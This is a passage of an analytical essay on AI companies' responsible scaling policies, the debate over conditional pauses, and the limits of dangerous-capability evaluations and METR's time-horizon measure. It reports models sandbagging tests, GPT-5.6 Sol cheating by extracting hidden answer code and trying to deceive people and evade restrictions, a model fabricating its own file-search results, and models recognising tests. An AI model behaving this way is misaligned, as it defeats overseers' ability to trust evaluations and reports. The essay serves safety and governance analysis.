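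*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) gave the most detailed plan. Companies would promise to stop at certain capability thresholds until they met safety targets. Early on, they would mostly need to show that their models weren't capable enough to take over. Governments would then turn the promises into law. By the time models might be capable of a takeover, researchers would hopefully know how to check what was going on inside them, and the law would require developers to pass that check before going further.

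Hubinger argued that companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future profits than profits they are already making, so it is easier to get them to commit before the strictest rules apply. He said voluntary promises would also make regulation easier, because governments are good at dealing with a minority of companies that ignore a standard most of the industry has accepted. He replied to people who wanted a pause that they must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that they should ask for the policies to include it.

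Supporters acknowledged that these policies had limits. Christiano guessed that a very good policy, properly implemented, might reduce risk by a factor of ten, but he thought it would be reasonable to object to private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction. He, Karnofsky and Hubinger all said regulation was necessary. Karnofsky and Hubinger disclosed in their posts that they had ties to Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy. Hubinger worked there and had helped draft the policy, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president.

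Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, thought this strategy was dishonest. They believed that many people in AI safety privately agreed with them but publicly promoted the policies, which gave politicians the impression that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also accused companies of safety-washing, or using Christiano's idea to look more careful than they were. Christiano replied in a comment on their post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, that he had never hidden his views. Another reader compared him to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and argued that this isn't dishonest if the person is open about wanting $20.

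I think the reader is right about honesty, but that doesn't settle whether the policies made a pause harder to get.

There was some evidence that they did. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's policy on a podcast. He described a pause as the extreme position at one end of the debate and said it "doesn't make much sense to me".

Campos's main objection was that the policies did not state how much risk was acceptable. American regulators require a nuclear reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Anthropic wrote that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, which could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Some forecasters and safety researchers Campos asked put the annual risk of extinction from such a model at more than 1%, and as high as 5%. This was an informal survey of people he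 knew, so the numbers are weak evidence. But his objection holds without them, because nobody can tell whether a threshold is set correctly unless the acceptable level of risk is stated.

Critics and supporters also disagreed about what companies should do by default. An if-then commitment lets a company continue until a test gives it a reason to stop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called in an open letter that spring for companies to pause first, and some critics wanted them to stay stopped until somebody had shown that it was safe to continue. In the comments on Hubinger's post, one defender of the letter accepted that the next generation of models probably wasn't an extinction risk. But he or she did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the chance of extinction below 1%, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

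This disagreement matters most when the tests are poor. If testers can reliably detect danger, both rules stop the same models. If they can't, an if-then commitment lets a dangerous model through, while a pause holds back a safe one. Hubinger's plan needed reliable tests of alignment, which he admitted nobody yet had, and government regulation. Both had to arrive before the models that required them. When a reader objected in early 2025 that voluntary policies were unlikely to make any company pause, Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step.

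### Where the chain can break

In early 2023, before any company had published such a policy, one scenario described how the whole plan might work. Leading companies agree on a shared set of tests in 2024 and let an outside board run them. Governments start to penalise companies that refuse. In 2027, a model at the leading company triggers a test for deception partway through training, and the company pauses the run. Researchers from several organisations work together to align the model and later confirm that it would have tried to take over.

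The scenario came with a list of ways it could fail and a rough probability for each, assuming that the earlier steps had worked:

1. Nobody develops useful tests in time (25%). For example, abilities might improve so suddenly that the important warning signs first appear in a model that is already dangerous.
2. The leading companies don't adopt the tests (10%). They may think their own checks are enough, or worry that less careful rivals will get ahead.
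3. A weaker standard wins (10%). Companies adopt somebody else's easier rules and feel that they have done their part.
4. Companies learn to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem (18%).
5. Designing the tests teaches companies how to build more powerful models (2%).
6. The alarm sounds and the company goes ahead anyway (20%).

The author called these numbers wild guesses. Multiplying the chances of success gives about a 39% chance that every step succeeds, even though no single step has more than a 25% chance of failing.

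The policies that companies wrote were more vulnerable to some of these failures than the scenario was. The companies had no shared agreement or outside board, and each chose its own tests and thresholds, which made it easier for a weak standard to pass as a strong one. Akash, a critic commenting on Hubinger's post, wanted policies to name specific tests, the scores that would stop training and the scores that would let it resume. Another commenter replied that writing such a policy was a hard, unsolved problem, and that its absence didn't show that Anthropic or METR was reckless.

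That may be fair, but vague conditions are easy to forget once models meet them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* later gave examples of commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system appeared to behave deceptively. Models have since appeared to do so, and companies did not pause.

The fourth failure also weakens one of Hubinger's arguments. He expected most dangerous capabilities to appear together, so testing for any one would give warning of the others. A commenter pointed out that companies trying to pass a test will try to suppress the capability it measures. The capabilities might then stop appearing together, and a good score would be weaker evidence about the rest.

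The sixth failure can happen even if the tests are excellent. In the scenario, the company's leaders know their model may be close to being able to overpower humanity. But they expect a competitor to have a similar model within weeks, so they add a few quick safeguards and release their own.

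## Why was the plan of conditional pauses largely given up?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer commits the company to pause whenever its safeguards are too weak for its models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that no test result had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

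The decision matters beyond Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

### What Anthropic changed

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The main differences between that version and the one from February 2026 are:

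| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or holds back the release | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
| Competitors are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but has to admit the overall risk and lobby the US government | Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |
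| Safeguards for future models | A series of AI Safety Levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
| Hackers backed by a state | Anthropic has to protect its weights from them at a higher level | Anthropic recommends this protection to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | The first threshold is a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | The only threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
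| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic weakened its promises about more capable models, but it kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could double the pace of AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue convincingly that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. It also promises to delay such a model if all the competitors with similar models have strong safety measures and its own measures are worse. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The second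 promise resembles what Campos asked for in 2023, but without the enforcement he wanted.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is true, but the old policy was valuable because it required Anthropic to pause.

The exception for careless competitors had been growing for some time. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency. By the second version, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were already conditional in principle.

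The tests had also become less exact. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin in October 2024, after about a year. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin, and that nobody could yet predict confidently how large the margin should be. It also doubled the time between rounds of tests to six months, because its teams had been rushing to meet the old schedule. Autonomous replication no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing.

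Some of these changes were sensible, and Anthropic also broadened the policy, for example by adding a threshold for AI research. But well before version 3, Anthropic had removed most of the numbers that an outsider could have held it to.

### Too dangerous to clear, not dangerous enough to prove

The plan depended on tests that could show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

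Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He now thinks he was wrong in 2023 to imagine that a model would cross a single line, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

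A developer in the grey zone can still take precautions if the burden is small. For its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic built classifiers, which are AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It could keep selling its models with the classifiers running. Pausing for months or years on the same evidence would be a far greater burden, and probably wouldn't convince anyone else to stop. Karnofsky expected people to see such a pause as raising a false alarm.

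Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. Two weeks before the new policy came out, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The new policy then dropped the entry-level threshold.

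The replacement threshold has been hard to define too, and Anthropic had revised it twice by July. In the July version, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet the second condition. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools made research much faster but something else slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace the same.

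Unclear results are especially awkward when one of the possible answers would hurt the company. Karnofsky says that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His account supports the policy change he wanted, but it is also embarrassing to admit about his employer.

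I think the most convincing argument for the change is that a company that judges its own tests will find it harder to be honest if an honest answer would shut it down. The new policy removes some of that pressure, but only by attaching weaker consequences to the answer.

### Politics and cost

Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher levels, and would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it says, politicians turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety made little progress with the US federal government. Anthropic also cites a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that nobody can currently secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies.

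According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the necessary security by then without a pause that might last years, or something close to one. Preparing for this level felt to him like choosing between long shots and gradual security improvements, made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

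Karnofsky also doesn't think the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would benefit from a trusted agreement to stop. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see anyone else's pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them. If those companies don't want a joint pause, better tests could have saved the plan only if the results changed their minds. But if he is wrong about them, Anthropic has made an agreement harder to reach by announcing that it doesn't expect one.

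Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they noted that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for strong regulation, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without also publishing the new kind of reports.

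Karnofsky believes that without the old policy, or something very much like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Building that resistance took work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a public goal that management supported. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is also unsure about security, where the company concentrated on protecting model weights and may have neglected duller measures that would have helped against many threats.

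He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Under the new roadmap, which follows this idea, Anthropic will publicly grade itself on its goals but won't stop training if it misses them. Karnofsky says its staff have debated whether the goals will be as powerful without the threat of a pause.

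### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He says they were meant to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. His earlier writing mostly fits this account, since it presented conditional promises as a route to regulation and mentioned exceptions for careless competitors.

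Other people at Anthropic had left a different impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them and they couldn't back out later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". After the change, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

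Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it didn't technically break it. But a promise that a company can rewrite is only useful if rewriting it would hurt the company, and people inside and outside Anthropic had talked as though it would. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. But he was surprised by how few critics specified who had promised what, or which decisions people had based on those promises.

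Habryka and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it wasn't going to follow, but that people should still hold it to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz compared this to an earlier episode, when many people had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. He advised giving the new commitments some weight, but less than the word "commitment" suggests.

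### How much of the field went into the plan?

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Habryka argued that the whole strategy had failed. He wrote that no company or country had truly signed up to if-then commitments, and that the few that had tried something similar regretted it. He added that nobody had clear capability tests to use as the "if". He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans of this kind, mostly to build organisations like METR and Apollo Research or to write policies inside companies and governments. He thought those people should have been telling policymakers directly that AI was dangerous and that they needed to slow it down.

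Hubinger also said that people should have less faith in the original plan because it depended on governments turning the promises into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Another commenter, who had disagreed with Habryka, said that Habryka's view of the policies had proved more accurate.

Several people disputed the 60%. One pointed out that much work had gone into understanding and reducing misalignment, and that this work didn't depend on anyone's promise to pause. They also said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the plan at least a year earlier. Habryka agreed that the evaluators had gone back to informing the public and policymakers, but said that much of their talent and money had come because of the original plan. He based this on conversations with people who were thinking of joining, and on his work assessing grants to the two organisations.

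Barnes replied that METR had taken very little experienced technical talent from AI safety. By her count, only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical jobs in the field before they joined. Another commenter recognised about half the names on the staff list from years of AI safety projects. Both could be right, because her count excluded students, grantmakers and people in policy. Barnes also named more than two dozen experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic, and a third commenter agreed with her that the company had drawn away far more technical talent than METR.

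Habryka then claimed more broadly that most people working seriously on AI safety had worked on these policies or had their priorities set by them. He thought nearly half of the field's talent was at Anthropic. When challenged, he said he had overstated the policy's role there, and that it probably accounted for 15–20% of the company's safety work. On those figures, the policy work at Anthropic took up at most 10% of the field's effort. For the plan to have taken up most of the field's effort, at least 80% of the people outside Anthropic would have had to work on it too, which is hard to believe.

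His estimate of 60% mostly left out the companies, so it might still be closer to the truth outside them. Hiring records and grant databases could settle much of this, but nobody in the discussion produced any. The participants would also need to agree on whether an evaluator who would have run the same tests anyway counts as working on conditional pauses. ARC's evaluations project existed before the first policy, so at least some evaluators would have run those tests anyway.

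### Would asking for a slowdown have worked better?

A defender of the policies replied that there had been too little political will for any kind of slowdown, and that campaigns for an immediate pause had done even worse than conditional pauses. But testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match, the defender argued, had changed how companies behaved and had influenced new laws.

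Habryka said he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He had in mind measures that would slow development gradually, such as making companies liable for harm, taxing AI chips or stopping the construction of data centres. He saw more interest in these than in if-then rules, and cited SB 1047, a California liability bill that never became law, and calls in Congress to stop building data centres. The defender pointed to laws passed in California and the European Union, which draw on the companies' safety policies.

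Habryka mostly counted proposals, on the grounds that very little regulation of frontier AI had passed, while his opponent mostly counted laws. A list of bills and what happened to each would resolve some of this disagreement, but not which side gets the credit for a law that makes companies publish a safety policy but doesn't make them stop. Karnofsky himself says that regulation had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses, although one reader thought the European rules already did.

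A list of bills can't show what would have happened if the evaluators had become lobbyists. Habryka believes that policymakers who think seriously about the danger nearly always conclude that they must prevent superintelligence, so he thinks support would have grown if more people had explained the danger. But he is relying on the policymakers he has seen reach this conclusion, who may have been unusually open to it. The lack of support for a pause doesn't refute him, because he complains that too few people were asking for a slowdown.

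The two sides disagreed less about when to stop than about how to make stopping possible, which is a political question that researchers can't answer by evaluating AI models. The defender thought a global pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no more catastrophic risk than a pause at the point the original policy implied, and would have deprived researchers of valuable opportunities to learn. Habryka said the ideal time to stop was probably around the capabilities he expected in early 2027. He would have supported an earlier pause mainly because it would have made later ones easier.

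One advocate of awareness campaigns suggested that funders pay for many small projects, survey people to see which ones changed their minds, and expand the best. This would give some evidence of whether people can be persuaded, though passing a law would take much more than a change in public opinion.

### What METR says it is for now

Barnes also explained in the discussion how METR expects to reduce risk. It wants to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, so it tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and upcoming AI systems are, and to be "boring and neutral", explaining instead of persuading. She thinks it is good to have an independent group of experts as a counterweight to AI companies.

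She gave three examples of how this could help. Governments may become much more willing to act at some point, and METR could then help them respond sensibly. Its staff could find problems with a company's safeguards that the company had missed. They could also make it more likely that companies share warning signs, such as a model acting against its developer's wishes, and that somebody analyses those signs well.

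Barnes thought this had been METR's broad aim all along, but said she would not be surprised if she had emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. She did emphasise them more in 2023, when she built her case for evaluations largely around them.

The new aim is easier for the tests to meet. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would not work as a trigger for a pause, because they depend so heavily on how the testers treat cheating. But an official can still learn from them that the model is very capable and that the usual measurements are becoming unreliable. The new aim also doesn't depend on any company keeping a promise made years earlier.

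But the new plan leaves open who will act on the information. Habryka said he was confused about how METR's measurements would make the world better, although he generally favours helping people understand what is happening. Mowshowitz expects the world to be surprised anyway.

It is fairly easy to check whether some parts of the plan work. If METR finds a flaw in a company's safeguards and the company fixes it, the review has probably done some good, especially if the company's own staff had looked for flaws and missed it. METR has probably also done some good if a company discloses an incident because METR asked about it. Press coverage of METR's measurements is weaker evidence of benefit, because people can read about a risk without doing anything differently.

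The plan for conditional pauses could fail in an obvious way, if a company crossed its threshold without adequate safeguards and carried on. It is much harder to check whether METR will be useful once governments want to act, because until then a well-prepared organisation could look much the same from the outside as a useless one. METR could give itself a clearer test by publishing yearly forecasts of what models will be able to do and how companies and governments will respond. Outsiders could then count how often people who had read the forecasts were still surprised.

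## What can a test establish about danger?

Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether the risk from its models was low or high. Most tests for danger have a similar problem, because testers learn much less when a model fails a task than when it succeeds. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, testers know it has that ability, but if it doesn't, it may lack the ability or the testers may have missed it.

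Barnett and Thiergart call a model's success on a test a lower bound on its ability, since the model can do at least that much. The bound is reliable, but only for tasks like those tested. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test correctly, testers can expect about 60% on similar questions. Real attacks, however, aren't limited to the kinds of questions in a test, and a model might do much better with a method the testers never tried.

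The success also has to come from doing the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, it showed that it could find hidden code, but not that it could do the task.

### Why a failure proves so little

A low score may understate what a model can do, because the testers may not have got the best out of it. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% at exploiting buffer overflows, a common bug in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

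The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what testers get it to do. A developer's safety margin has to cover this gap, but nobody knows its size in advance.

The task may also be a poor stand-in for the real danger. *Declare and Justify* explains that a stand-in works only if a model that can't do the test task also can't do the dangerous one. If there is another way to cause the harm, a model's failure on the test is much less reassuring. For example, a model that can't earn money online might still spread if somebody gave it free servers.

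Finally, the model may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognised a hacking test could do badly on it, and its developer would then install weaker security than the model needed.

### What a hundred failures would prove

Suppose testers ask a model to do something dangerous 100 times, the attempts are independent, and they all fail. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

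(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at most about 3% of the time. That may be good enough if someone will only try twice, but if users make 10,000 attempts, a 3% success rate would produce about 300 successes.

More trials lower the bound, but slowly. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it would take about 30,000 failures in a row to show that 10,000 attempts would produce at most one success on average. It would take about 3 million to show that the chance of even one success in those attempts was below 1%.

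Independent attempts are also hard to get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If 100 trials consist of ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the testers have only ten independent results. If the model fails all ten tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks it can do is about 26%.

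The calculation also applies only to the model as the testers used it. If users found a way to raise the success rate as much as Naptime did, a true rate of 3% would become more than 40%. Running more trials would not rule this out, because they all use the same setup.

### What developers would have to justify

Barnett and Thiergart, who both work at MIRI, think developers should publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. In *Declare and Justify* they list three assumptions about existing models, and judge each separately for misuse by people and for an AI system acting on its own:

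| Assumption | Misuse by people | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps justifiable, but hard if the attacker is a state | Much harder, since the AI may notice threats that people don't |
| Failing the test task means failing the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable with enough expertise | Unclear, since the AI may not need the skills that the task measures |
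| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how anyone could justify it |

Misuse is easier to test for than harm by an AI system acting on its own, because testers only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do harm. They can use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or fine-tune the model themselves, while the public can't. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. To test a system that might act on its own, they would have to find every way to do harm that the system could find for itself.

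The two papers are more pessimistic about predicting what the next model will do. Developers hope to see a weaker warning ability early enough to act before the dangerous one appears, but the two could arrive together, for instance because better scaffolding improves both. A developer can test a finished model for misuse risks before releasing it, but a badly misaligned model might do its damage earlier, during training or internal use.

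Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions. Their rule is to halt development when there is no good justification, so a regulator who applied it strictly might have to stop frontier development today, whatever the test results were. Barnett and Thiergart would still run the tests, which can reveal danger and help people prepare for it, but would not let developers use them to argue that a model is safe.

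Their argument is strongest for models that come close to passing, and weaker for a model like text-davinci-003, which made up the results of its own file search. Better scaffolding might have fixed that mistake, but hardly anyone would expect it to have made the model able to survive on the internet. ARC's early verdict on GPT-4 also held up fairly well after the public got access to the model. When a model comes nowhere near passing, its failure can be good evidence, though never proof, that it lacks the ability.

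### Barnes's answer and Hubinger's alternative

In 2023, Barnes suggested that testers could address these problems by fine-tuning the model on the task itself and by testing often enough that its abilities wouldn't grow much between tests.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might expose sandbagging where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws. But nobody can supply examples of a kind of flaw that no human has discovered. Frequent testing helps only if abilities improve gradually.

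In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger trusted behavioural tests for capabilities but not for alignment, because fine-tuning only works against a model that pretends to be incapable. Such a model scores badly in training, so training changes it. A model that pretends to be well behaved already scores well, which leaves training nothing to correct. Testers also have no set of correct answers for alignment, as they do for a programming task.

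So Hubinger proposed testing the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understood what sort of model it had trained and why the model had turned out that way. The more capable the model, the more understanding it would need. He thought the public would find this reasonable, since other industries don't normally sell powerful products they don't understand. He also feared that if everyone came to treat a pass on a behavioural test as proof of safety, it would be almost impossible to get developers to work on the problem of deception.

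Hubinger himself said that nobody knew how to test for understanding. One candidate was causal scrubbing, which checks an explanation of a model by scrambling whatever is irrelevant according to the explanation. If the model still behaves the same way, the explanation passes. But somebody could pass the test by claiming that every part of the model matters for everything it does, because that would leave nothing to scramble. He looked at several other methods and found them insufficient too.

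### How a good test ran out of room

METR's time horizon shows how quickly AI progress can use up even a carefully designed test. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

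*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The same month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released about ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her "forecasts for software engineering capabilities already feel much too conservative."

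Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite was nearly saturated. A test can only compare models that get some of it right and some of it wrong, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. A very good model and an extremely good one will both score 100%. METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its time horizon, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

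Suppose b is 1 in the curve and the suite has 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would solve 28.7 of them on average, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would solve 30.1. The difference is only one or two tasks, so a few doubtful successes can greatly change the estimated horizon.

METR's published ranges widened accordingly. METR gave a fairly tight one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025:

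| Model | Estimated horizon | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out cheating attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 880 |

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Better statistics probably wouldn't have helped much. METR (2026) looked at how modelling choices affect the results and thought more complex models were relatively unlikely to move estimates outside their existing error bars. METR needed harder tasks, but these take people days or weeks, so timing people on them is expensive. Many of the completion times for METR's longest tasks were already guesses.

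METR released a revised version in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it, and the paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revised version includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these again give testers some failures to measure, but in at least the first case a person has to decide what counts as a success.

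### Is the time horizon a useful evaluation?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, worried that much of the work on evaluations had no better justification than that something had to be done. He proposed four criteria for a useful one, and said he often saw proposals that failed them all:

1. Testers can measure it with scientific rigour.
2. It gives information at many levels of ability, not just around one threshold.
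3. It focuses on abilities that are clearly worrying.
4. It motivates useful responses.

The time horizon is a good test of these criteria because it is probably the best-known evaluation in AI safety. Its record on rigour is mixed. METR publishes its method and much of its data, and a computer can mark the tasks. But Ngo warned that every arbitrary choice gives testers another chance to get the answer they prefer, and the choice of how to score cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result by a factor of more than 20. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR based its human times on a small, biased sample of its peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

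That is too harsh, but real work does seem to be harder for models than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. By contrast, even METR's lowest estimate gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, a 50% chance of success at tasks of about 11 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data like these as proof that forecasts based on the chart are badly misleading. The data do show that the hours on the chart aren't hours of ordinary work. But the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, so the two measures differ more on how capable models are than on whether they are improving fast.

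The time horizon does much better on Ngo's second criterion. METR has used it to compare models from GPT-2 onwards, whereas a pass mark would have been informative for perhaps a year. The scale is uneven, though. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen.

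It does poorly on the third criterion, because most people aren't frightened by a model that can finish a long programming job. Ngo made the same complaint about tests of automated AI research, which he thought worried only people who already believed in the danger.

Ngo's fourth criterion is whether a result leads people to do something useful. METR used the time horizon to argue that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk, which is a useful response of a kind. Elsewhere the time-horizon chart has mostly encouraged people to go faster. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and investors study the chart for signs of a slowdown. Ngo expected model releases, demonstrations and real accidents to be much better than evaluations at getting people to act. He advised designers to aim for either insight or persuasion,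 and by that standard the time horizon succeeded until models became too capable for it to measure.

### When the model knows it is a test

Harder tasks can fix saturation, but they don't help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions.

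METR found this partly reassuring because the bad behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught it. METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

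Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model can't recognise the tests and passes only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 20% to less than 3%. If it usually recognises them and passes 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to 19%.

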